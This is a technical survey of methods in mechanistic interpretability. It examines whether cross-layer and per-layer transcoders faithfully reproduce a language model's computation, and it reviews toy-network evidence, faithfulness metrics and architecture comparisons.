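# Training objectives and constraints for making replacement models mechanistically faithful

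## What does it mean for a replacement model to compute differently, and what must a remedy achieve?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse engineer trained neural networks to follow the calculation behind an output. One of their main tools is the replacement model, a copy of a language model in which sparse, more readable layers replace some of the original ones. They trace calculations through the copy because the original is too tangled to read directly. Their findings apply to the original only if both models reach an answer by the same steps, and the usual training does not require this. The proposed remedies change either the replacement's architecture or its loss, the quantity that training minimises.

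### The parts of a replacement model

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector of numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $l$ makes two additions:

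$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

The attention heads $h$ bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron activations, and maps those activations back into the residual stream with another matrix.

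Neurons are poor units to study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A transcoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a wide, sparse layer that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

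Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when it is active, and its decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the output. A transcoder can have millions of features, but only a small number are active on any one token. An earlier feature's effect on a later one through the residual stream is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. This dot product is the same for every input.

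A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates a single MLP, and its features write only to that MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of a network's MLPs together, and each of its features reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds Anthropic's method for tracing calculations on CLTs because several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn, which is called cross-layer superposition. A CLT can describe this with one feature, while a set of PLTs needs a chain of near-duplicates.

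The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues built one from the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) they trained for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. They had excluded prompts whose next token the original predicted easily or incorrectly.

### What the standard loss asks for

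Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The CLT computes feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

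$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty, where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty approximates a count of active features.

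Neither term in the loss depends on which layer's features produced a correct reconstruction. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in the next. A CLT could copy this with one feature that turns A into B and another, a layer later, that turns B into C. It could also use a single early feature that reads A and writes both B and C. If the relation between A and C is simple enough for one feature to fit, both solutions have zero reconstruction error. Once the tanh has levelled off, the two-feature solution adds about $2\lambda$ to the loss and the single feature adds about $\lambda$, so the loss is lower for the solution that omits the network's second step.

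PLTs have almost the same loss, but without the writes to later layers. Dunefsky and colleagues use $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$. They call the first term the "faithfulness loss", which can mislead because the term measures only how closely the transcoder's output matches the MLP's.

### Same output, different steps

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same computational steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains the contrast with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place, while merge sort sorts the two halves separately and then interleaves them. Both return the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart, but changing the list partway through the sort can. Swapping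 two items that insertion sort has yet to reach leaves the final list correct, whereas swapping two items in one of merge sort's sorted halves makes it wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the replacement and the original respond alike to perturbations. They note that accurate reconstruction cannot establish it, because a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function and fail on other inputs. For example, to study a single prompt, they add the CLT's errors back in as fixed corrections. The replacement then matches the original's outputs exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

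*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises the field for calling a CLT faithful when its outputs match the original model's. It argues that this behavioural criterion can't distinguish between two mechanisms with the same behaviour, so the readable parts of the CLT might correspond to nothing in the original. The criticism is right about output-matching scores but less fair to Ameisen and colleagues, who list output matching under "sufficiency" and test faithfulness separately by intervention.

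The problem became serious when researchers moved from modelling representation to modelling computation. Olah says he underappreciated the importance of this change at the time. The older tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of sparse features. An SAE with badly chosen features may be of little use for following a calculation, but it is still a valid description of what the activations contain. A transcoder replaces the calculation itself, and it can have readable features and low error on the training data while calculating its output differently from the original model. It may then behave differently from the original on other data.

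A transcoder must match the network layer by layer, which gives some protection against computing differently. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The protection looks weaker for CLTs. All the intermediate states must still match, but the loss doesn't require a later state to depend on the one before it, so a CLT can compute both from the same early features.

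Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder might capture the true mechanism in a clumsy way, such as by using many discrete features to cover a smooth, multidimensional one. He thinks this makes the mechanism harder to understand, whereas unfaithfulness defeats the purpose of studying the transcoder. It can be hard to tell which problem a real transcoder has. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues discuss transcoders that describe addition with lookup-table features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", though other work suggests that the network arranges numbers geometrically and adds them with simple transformations. They call the lookup table accurate in some sense but inefficient, and say that it misses key structure. These faults make the description less simple, and perhaps less faithful too.

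### The two failures

A shortcut feature writes a later layer's result directly, bypassing an intermediate step that the network performs. In a small Boolean network with hand-set weights, a CLT reproduced every output using only shortcut features, and none of its second-layer features were active.

A datapoint feature memorises an input that recurs in the transcoder's training data, although the original layer does nothing special with that input. Olah produced one by repeating a single input while training a transcoder to imitate the absolute-value function.

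Shortcut features are hard to get rid of because they resemble features that usefully collapse repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. If the seven were only amplifying one another, the CLT's account is a fair summary. But the PLTs also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other, and the CLT's graph doesn't show this. To the extent that the original model does the same thing, they write, the CLT is unfaithful. Interrupting what one layer passes to the next would distinguish the two cases, because behaviour that depends on an intermediate result will fail, while behaviour that several layers support together should survive. A good remedy would restore the Denmark step without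 bringing back all seven Copenhagen features.

### Does faithfulness matter beyond unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers disagree about why it matters when a replacement model skips a step. One view is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, the Boolean example is incomplete until someone tests inputs other than plus or minus one and shows that the CLT fails where the original network does not. A related objection is that a single layer could compute the whole Boolean function correctly, so it is unclear why missing the two-step circuit should count as a fault.

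On the opposing view, faithfulness is the stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, including pairs they were never tested on, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. Defenders of this view add that people train a CLT to learn how the original model solved the task, with good reconstruction only a means to that end. A one-step account of a two-step calculation is wrong about how the task was solved, however well it predicts the output.

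In practice the positions differ less than they seem to, because altering a value halfway through a network gives the later layers an unfamiliar input, and the two multiplication programs would react differently to a corrupted partial sum. The disagreement matters most for the choice of tests. Testing the replacement on new kinds of text is enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers on such text, but editing one step of a calculation, or checking that the model performed it at all, requires intervening on that step.

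### Measuring gains in faithfulness

Toy models give the cleanest evidence, because the researcher knows the true algorithm and can check whether the replacement found it. They also show that a low error guarantees little. In a testbed with known features, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a transcoder with a normalised error of only 0.01, yet its value vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. The similarity for an SAE was lower, at 0.465. However, toy models are small, so a replacement can use solutions that may not be feasible for a language model, such as a lookup table covering the Boolean network's 16 possible inputs.

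For real networks, where the true algorithm is unknown, the most common substitute is Jacobian alignment. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it records how the layer would respond to any very small change in a given input. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP and its replacement, averaged over inputs:

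$$\frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle_F}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. Transcoders score poorly on this measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured about 0.3 for a transcoder on one layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. Part of the reason is that a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active feature, so its rank cannot exceed the number of active features, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. They also found that alignment seemed to get worse as transcoders grew, which suggests that larger dictionaries alone will not solve the problem. A perfect score is probably the wrong target, though. Olah expects superposition to leave small, irrelevant effects in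 the MLP's Jacobian that a good replacement should ignore.

Jacobians describe only infinitesimal changes. Researchers test larger changes with interventions, in which they suppress or amplify a feature and check whether the effects match the replacement model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the upstream feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. For a single prompt, they also made matching perturbations in the original model and the replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. The interventions in the case studies were coarse, because the team usually perturbed groups of features together and reported the layer at which the effect was largest.

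Another test changes the conditions under which the replacement runs. In the clean-input regime, every replaced layer reads the original model's activations. In the error-propagating regime, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier replaced layers. A third regime replaces only one layer at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reason that a replacement which exactly copied each MLP's computation would score about the same in all three. They trained PLTs on a four-layer language model to match its final predictions. PLTs trained on clean inputs raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean inputs, and by roughly 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could propagate. CLTs showed the same pattern. A replacement that fails this test is fitted to one regime. Passing is weaker evidence that the replacement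 copies the computation, because a layer with the right input-output behaviour would pass whatever its internal steps were.

Some researchers also retrain the replacement model with a different random seed and count the features that reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard recurrence as a condition for calling a feature real. Bushnaq and colleagues are less sure how much recurrence should count, since a network might have many equally faithful decompositions.

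### Measuring costs

A remedy's drawbacks usually appear first as worse reconstruction. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the original output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Ameisen and colleagues reached a closely related normalised error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer model with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, with 30 million.

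FVU treats all errors in the activations alike, including those that have no effect on what the model predicts. Researchers therefore also insert the replacement into the model and measure the effect on its predictions. KL divergence measures how far the distribution over next tokens moves, and cross-entropy (CE) degradation measures how much the prediction loss rises. These measures can rank replacements differently from FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. This gave lower KL than transcoders but substantially higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to behaviour. A remedy may therefore raise FVU without losing anything that matters to behaviour, and we can't tell from FVU alone whether it has.

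Reconstruction figures mean little without L0, the average number of features active on a token, because more active features make any target easier to fit. The two CLTs above had L0 values of 88 and 235. Comparing L0 between architectures requires care because a PLT feature has one decoder vector, while an early CLT feature may have dozens. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore report sparsity in three ways, one of which counts active parameters.

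Interpretability is the least settled measure. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Automated tests have since largely replaced human judges. In intruder detection, a language model sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and picks out the one that does not. Sort evals measure how well a feature's activating texts distinguish it from other features. Results depend heavily on which texts are used. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons score about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but clearly worse across the full range. A graph can also be unreadable even when its individual features are readable. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3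 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, so a remedy that restores missing steps will tend to make graphs longer.

The last drawback is the compute needed for training. A CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, but about $n/2$ times as many decoder parameters in a network of $n$ layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours to train on one H100 graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times the training data, they estimate 3,844 hours. With equal training compute, they found that CLTs matched or outperformed PLTs, depending on the metric, because a CLT needs fewer features in total.

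## Does confining each feature to its own layer recover the skipped steps?

The most direct way to prevent shortcut features is to stop features from writing to later layers. This turns a CLT into a set of PLTs, so it needs no new method. In a small network whose algorithm researchers know, PLTs recover the missing step. Evidence from language models also favors PLTs, but it is weaker. Switching to PLTs loses the main advantage of CLTs, that one feature can represent something many layers build together.

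### A network with a known second step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible inputs. The network consists of two MLPs with residual connections and no attention, and the researchers set its weights by hand. Layer 0 has four neurons:

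$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When a and b differ, either e or f equals 1 and the other is 0. When a and b are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same job for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines the two results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

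The sum reaches 2 only if both XORs are true, so i is 1 on four of the inputs and 0 on the other 12. Each of the nine values, from a to i, has its own direction in the residual stream.

The team then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs, rescaling the activations so that errors in both layers counted equally. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated a layer-1 feature. In a run with about two active features per input, eight layer-0 features produced the entire reconstruction. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. The CLT therefore describes two parallel one-step calculations, one from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and one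 from the inputs directly to i.

It's easy to see why one step is enough on these inputs. The following formula gives the right value of i for all 16 of them without using e, f, g or h:

$$i = \sum_{s,t\,\in\,\{-1,+1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

Each of the formula's four terms equals 1 on one of the true inputs and 0 on the other 15 inputs. The formula and the network can disagree on other numbers. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and then i = 1, while the formula gives 0. The trained CLT's features differ in detail from these four terms, so the CLT might fail on different inputs.

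PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, and they recovered the second step. The layer-1 encoder had nonzero weights only on the directions for e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the expression was true. This matches the hand-set neuron.

The per-layer restriction made this result more likely but did not guarantee it, because a feature that writes only to its own layer can still read information from any earlier layer. The residual stream at layer 1 still contains a, b, c and d, since the first MLP adds to the stream without erasing anything. A PLT could have placed four features in layer 1, one for each term of the formula above, and produced i directly from the original inputs. At most one of those features would be active on any input, so the sparsity penalty would be about the same as for a single feature that reads e, f, g and h.

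### Signs of skipping in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for two effects that their toy result predicts. If early features replace computation that belongs to later layers, a CLT should have more active features in its early layers than in its late ones. Early features should also account for most of the contribution in attribution graphs, which trace how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

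For the test of active features, Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had about 10,000 features per layer, with an L0 of roughly 12 to 15 per layer. Researchers usually train each PLT separately, but the team trained them jointly by summing the loss over all layers, as they did for the CLT. This controlled for the possibility that layer 0 might simply need more features than later layers. The jointly trained PLTs had a similar L0 in every layer. In the CLT, L0 in layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse.

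The control shows that the activations alone don't explain the uneven profile, but even a perfectly faithful CLT could have one. If several layers build one feature together, the CLT should represent it once, at the first of those layers, while PLTs need a copy at each. Early layers would then have more active features even though no step was missing. An L0 of zero in a layer whose neurons are clearly active, as in the Boolean network, is a much stronger sign of a skipped step.

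The attribution test used Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. The team compared an openly available CLT with PLTs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of trained dictionaries. They used 60 prompts, although the caption to their plot says 45, divided equally among memorised passages, prompts they wrote themselves and sentences from the internet. For each prompt they computed the share of the top prediction's positive attribution that came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

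$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, $w_e$ is the weight of an edge, and $L$ is the last layer. The share grew roughly linearly with depth with PLTs, but with the CLT it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all of the attribution came from layers 0 and 1.

Some of this difference comes from how the measure assigns credit. A CLT feature counts towards the layer it reads from, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes 20 layers later. Splitting its attribution among the layers it writes to would spread it over more of the network. The two sets of transcoders also came from different training projects, so this comparison, unlike the GPT-2 one, doesn't isolate the effect of cross-layer writes. Lange and colleagues describe their language-model evidence as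 preliminary.

### Two explanations of one licence

The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised this phrase and predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model just retrieves the phrase or also uses its general knowledge of grammar, and the two kinds of transcoder led to different conclusions.

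In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the prediction. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Lange and colleagues conclude from this graph that general grammatical circuits stay active during recall, and that a few memorised associations correct their output.

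The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active on almost everything. The team found no counterpart to the verb-list features in this graph. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model looks up a memorised sequence and makes little use of grammar.

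Some of the evidence for the verb-list features comes from outside the PLT graph. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. When the researchers steered the features by −0.7 times their activation, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They then invented a licence with a similar list of verbs, and the same intervention moved the predictions towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing". Since the model can't have memorised an invented licence, the features' directions must have some general grammatical role in Gemma.

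These tests make it hard to defend the CLT graph as a complete account. A CLT could reasonably merge an intermediate feature into a licence-memorisation feature if the two were always active together, but the verb-list features are active in many other texts. The tests don't show why the CLT lacks these features. A shortcut may have replaced them, or the CLT may have missed them, as any dictionary of limited size will miss some features. Lange and colleagues answer the second explanation by arguing that the loss makes the CLT omit middle-layer features systematically, because an extra decoder on an active early feature adds little to the loss. They have also noticed that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences in general, which they can't yet explain and which makes it hard to generalise from the licence example.

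Steering also doesn't measure how much the verb-list features contribute when nobody intervenes, because pushing a model along a grammatical direction will change the grammar of its output even if the model didn't use that direction for its original answer.

### Features that write far ahead

A different line of evidence uses the weights of CLTs, without any prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers. For feature $f$, which reads at layer $L$, they define the cross-layer decoder ratio as

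$$\text{CLDR}(f,L) = \frac{\sum_{L'>L}\lVert W_{\text{dec},f}^{L\to L'}\rVert_2^2}{\sum_{L'\ge L}\lVert W_{\text{dec},f}^{L\to L'}\rVert_2^2}$$

A feature that writes only to its own layer scores 0, and one that writes only to later layers scores 1. They then measured the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder direction and the closest neuron input direction in the layer where the feature reads. They did this for two public CLTs, one on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer and one on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer Meta model, with 32,768 per layer.

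Features that relied more on cross-layer decoders resembled neurons less. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers the researchers plotted. Most features that matched no neuron had cross-layer ratios above 0.8, while late layers also had a separate group of neuron-like features with ratios around 0.5. The ratio depends on depth. In a 16-layer model, a feature that wrote equally to its own layer and every later one would score about 0.94 in layer 0 but 0.75 in layer 12. Depth doesn't explain the correlations, though, because each one compares features within a single layer.

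Shabalin and Piotrowski take the result as a sign that cross-layer connections are not faithful. Their argument depends on a separate finding that features matching a neuron account for almost all of a PLT's Jacobian alignment with the original MLP, while the other features have an alignment of only about 0.05 by themselves. If the same is true of CLTs, the features with the longest reach least reflect how the network responds to small changes.

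This second step is uncertain, because the researchers didn't measure Jacobian alignment for the CLTs. Genuine cross-layer superposition would also produce the negative correlation. If neurons in five consecutive layers each contributed a little to one feature, the CLT feature representing it would match no single neuron in the first of those layers and would need strong decoders to the other four. A shortcut feature would have the same two properties, so the correlation shows that long-range features are unlike neurons, but not that they are wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary and note that it comes from two narrow CLTs.

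### What per-layer writes cost

PLTs take less compute to train than CLTs with the same number of features, and researchers can train them one layer at a time. But confining each feature to one layer makes the resulting graphs harder to read.

Much of the difficulty comes from repetition across layers. In many models the residual stream's norm grows exponentially with depth, and each layer divides its input by that norm before using it, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their 18-layer model and cite it as a reason many layers perform the same function. PLTs need a separate feature in each of those layers, as with the seven consecutive Copenhagen features.

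Long chains also break easily. If the PLT at one layer has no feature for the repeated concept, the path breaks there and the researcher can't follow it back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. The missing contribution goes into an error node, which represents whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct and has no inputs.

Two scores measure how much of the model's computation the features capture. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the prediction that travels through features without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit to paths that include an error node. Ameisen and colleagues report both for a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The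 CLT's replacement score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for PLTs of the same total size, but the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Path length probably explains most of this pattern. If a share $p$ of each node's input is free of error, a path with $k$ steps avoids errors with a probability of roughly $p^k$. Using the completeness scores as $p$ and the average path lengths from the capital-city prompt as $k$ gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for PLTs, close to the measured scores. The calculation is rough and combines figures from two prompts, but it suggests that CLTs score well largely because their paths are short. A path can be short because the CLT has merged repeated steps or because it has skipped a real one, so a higher replacement score is poor evidence that a CLT is more faithful than PLTs.

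The same problem affects a recent improvement to CLTs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all the layers of a CLT share one budget of active features, whereas the usual version gives each layer the same number. With 360 active features per token in both cases, sharing raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. One explanation is that layers need different numbers of features, which would make the uneven L0 profile on GPT-2 less worrying. Another possibility is that sharing moved more of the budget to early features with shorter paths. We can't determine from these scores which explanation is right.

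Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared the architectures on open models in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). On GPT-2 small, they trained PLTs and CLTs with roughly equal numbers of parameters, which allowed the PLTs four times as many features per layer. On 260 prompts, the CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given L0, and CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers describe PLTs as worse, but "not dramatically worse". Someone who wants to see intermediate steps might reasonably use PLTs despite that difference.

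They also tested whether a simpler connection could provide the same benefit. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an additional linear map from the layer's input to its output, which lets earlier features pass through to later layers without separate decoders. On GPT-2, it reduced reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the replacement score. On Llama, it gave some advantage, though less than a CLT. If cross-layer decoders only carried information forward linearly, skip transcoders should have done better. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues leave open the question of what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

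Confining each feature to its own layer had almost no disadvantage in a comparison on image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that matches images with text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* The model divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a token that summarises the whole image. The researchers replaced all 12 MLPs, so that errors could build up from layer to layer, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly.

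| Dataset | Original | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% | 80.46% | 80.86% |

PLTs did slightly better when the replacement covered every token, and CLTs when it covered only the summary token. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the two as very similar. They preferred the CLT because its decoders let them divide each layer's reconstruction into contributions from earlier layers. Most of the reconstruction came from the same layer for patches, but from many layers for the summary token. They attribute the summary token's result to the model gradually gathering information about the whole image.

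A CLT full of shortcuts could give the same result for the summary token. To check their scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring source layer from the CLT's reconstruction of the final layer, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. When they kept only the top four sources, accuracy was 80.56%. This confirms that the scores identify the important terms in the CLT's sum, but not that the original final layer gets the same information directly from those earlier layers.

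### Does the extra step exist in the original?

In the Boolean network, the step that PLTs reveal but the CLT misses is real, because the researchers put it there. In a language model, such a step may be an artifact of the PLTs. Lange and colleagues accept this possibility for the MIT licence, where Gemma might use a shallow lookup that the CLT describes correctly.

Genuine cross-layer superposition can easily lead a PLT to include a step that the original model doesn't perform. Suppose that layers 5 and 6 each compute half of a feature from the same earlier information, and that neither uses the other's result. The residual stream that layer 6 reads already contains layer 5's half, which predicts layer 6's output very well. A PLT at layer 6 may learn to read that half because doing so is simpler than reconstructing the original calculation. The graph will then show layer 5 causing layer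 6's output, although the two layers worked in parallel. This is the reverse of the CLT's error in the Boolean network, and the reconstruction loss detects neither error.

PLTs can also be unfaithful within a single layer, where skipped steps are not an issue. Olah produced his unfaithful absolute-value transcoder in a one-layer network, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the low Jacobian alignment in Gemma 3 4B using a PLT.

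Ameisen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running their perturbation test on both PLT and CLT replacements of their 18-layer model. The direction of the effects matched the original model about equally well for both, whereas PLTs should have done clearly better if cross-layer writes were the main source of unfaithfulness. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLT replacements errors built up slightly faster over the following layers. The researchers suggest that the CLT benefits from shorter paths, because errors have fewer steps over which to compound. These averages could hide a few important skipped steps, so they don't contradict the toy model, but confining features seems to have little effect on faithfulness across the model as a whole.

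A direct path in a graph isn't necessarily a mistake either. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B in which Texas features activate features for saying "Austin", while other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. A network can learn a common fact both ways, and a replacement model that removed every direct path would then be unfaithful because it would leave out a path the network uses.

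### Cutting the connection between layers

An intervention on the original model could settle such cases, but it has to remove only what one layer passes to the next. Removing a neuron or a whole layer would not settle them, because the output will get worse whether that layer performs a separate step or contributes to a feature that several layers share.

Let $u_5$ be the part of layer 5's output that carries the feature in question. The researcher subtracts $u_5$ from the input to layer 6's MLP but leaves it in the residual stream for everything after that MLP. Layer 6's contribution should survive if the two layers work in parallel, and disappear if it depends on layer 5's result. In the Boolean network, removing e, f, g and h from layer 1's input makes $i = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ for every network input, so the network wrongly outputs "false" in the four cases where the expression is true.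 Lange and colleagues cut this connection and confirmed that doing so broke the network, which shows that the CLT incorrectly represents the two layers as working in parallel.

Repeated amplification complicates the interpretation because a layer may read a feature and write more of it, which makes it depend on the earlier layer without adding a new step to the calculation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly, and notes that existing evidence for cross-layer superposition often fits both. In one case, researchers found dictionary features that had strong decoders in most layers and whose directions drifted gradually with depth. Several layers could have built those features together, or one layer could have formed them and later layers strengthened them.

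If layer 6 depends on layer 5 and writes in nearly the same direction, it is probably amplifying layer 5's feature. If it instead writes in a largely orthogonal direction, it has turned one feature into another, and a faithful replacement should show both features.

The standard interventions on CLT features can't substitute for this experiment. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and in the original model its effect on one of them may cause its effect on the next. Adding all its decoder vectors during a normal run could therefore count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed throughout the chosen range of layers. But this stops each layer in that range from responding to changes in the layers before it, and a test for skipped steps has to measure that response.

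Lange and colleagues ran the experiment only on the toy Boolean network, where each value has its own direction. It is harder in a language model, because a researcher first has to choose the direction to remove, probably using a transcoder whose faithfulness is in doubt, and other features may share part of that direction. The Copenhagen prompt would be a good test on a real model. If the model actually derives Denmark from Copenhagen, hiding the Copenhagen features from the layer that first writes Denmark should remove Denmark from that layer's output, and the CLT graph that leaves out this step would be wrong.

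## Can penalties or limits on long-range writes prevent shortcuts?

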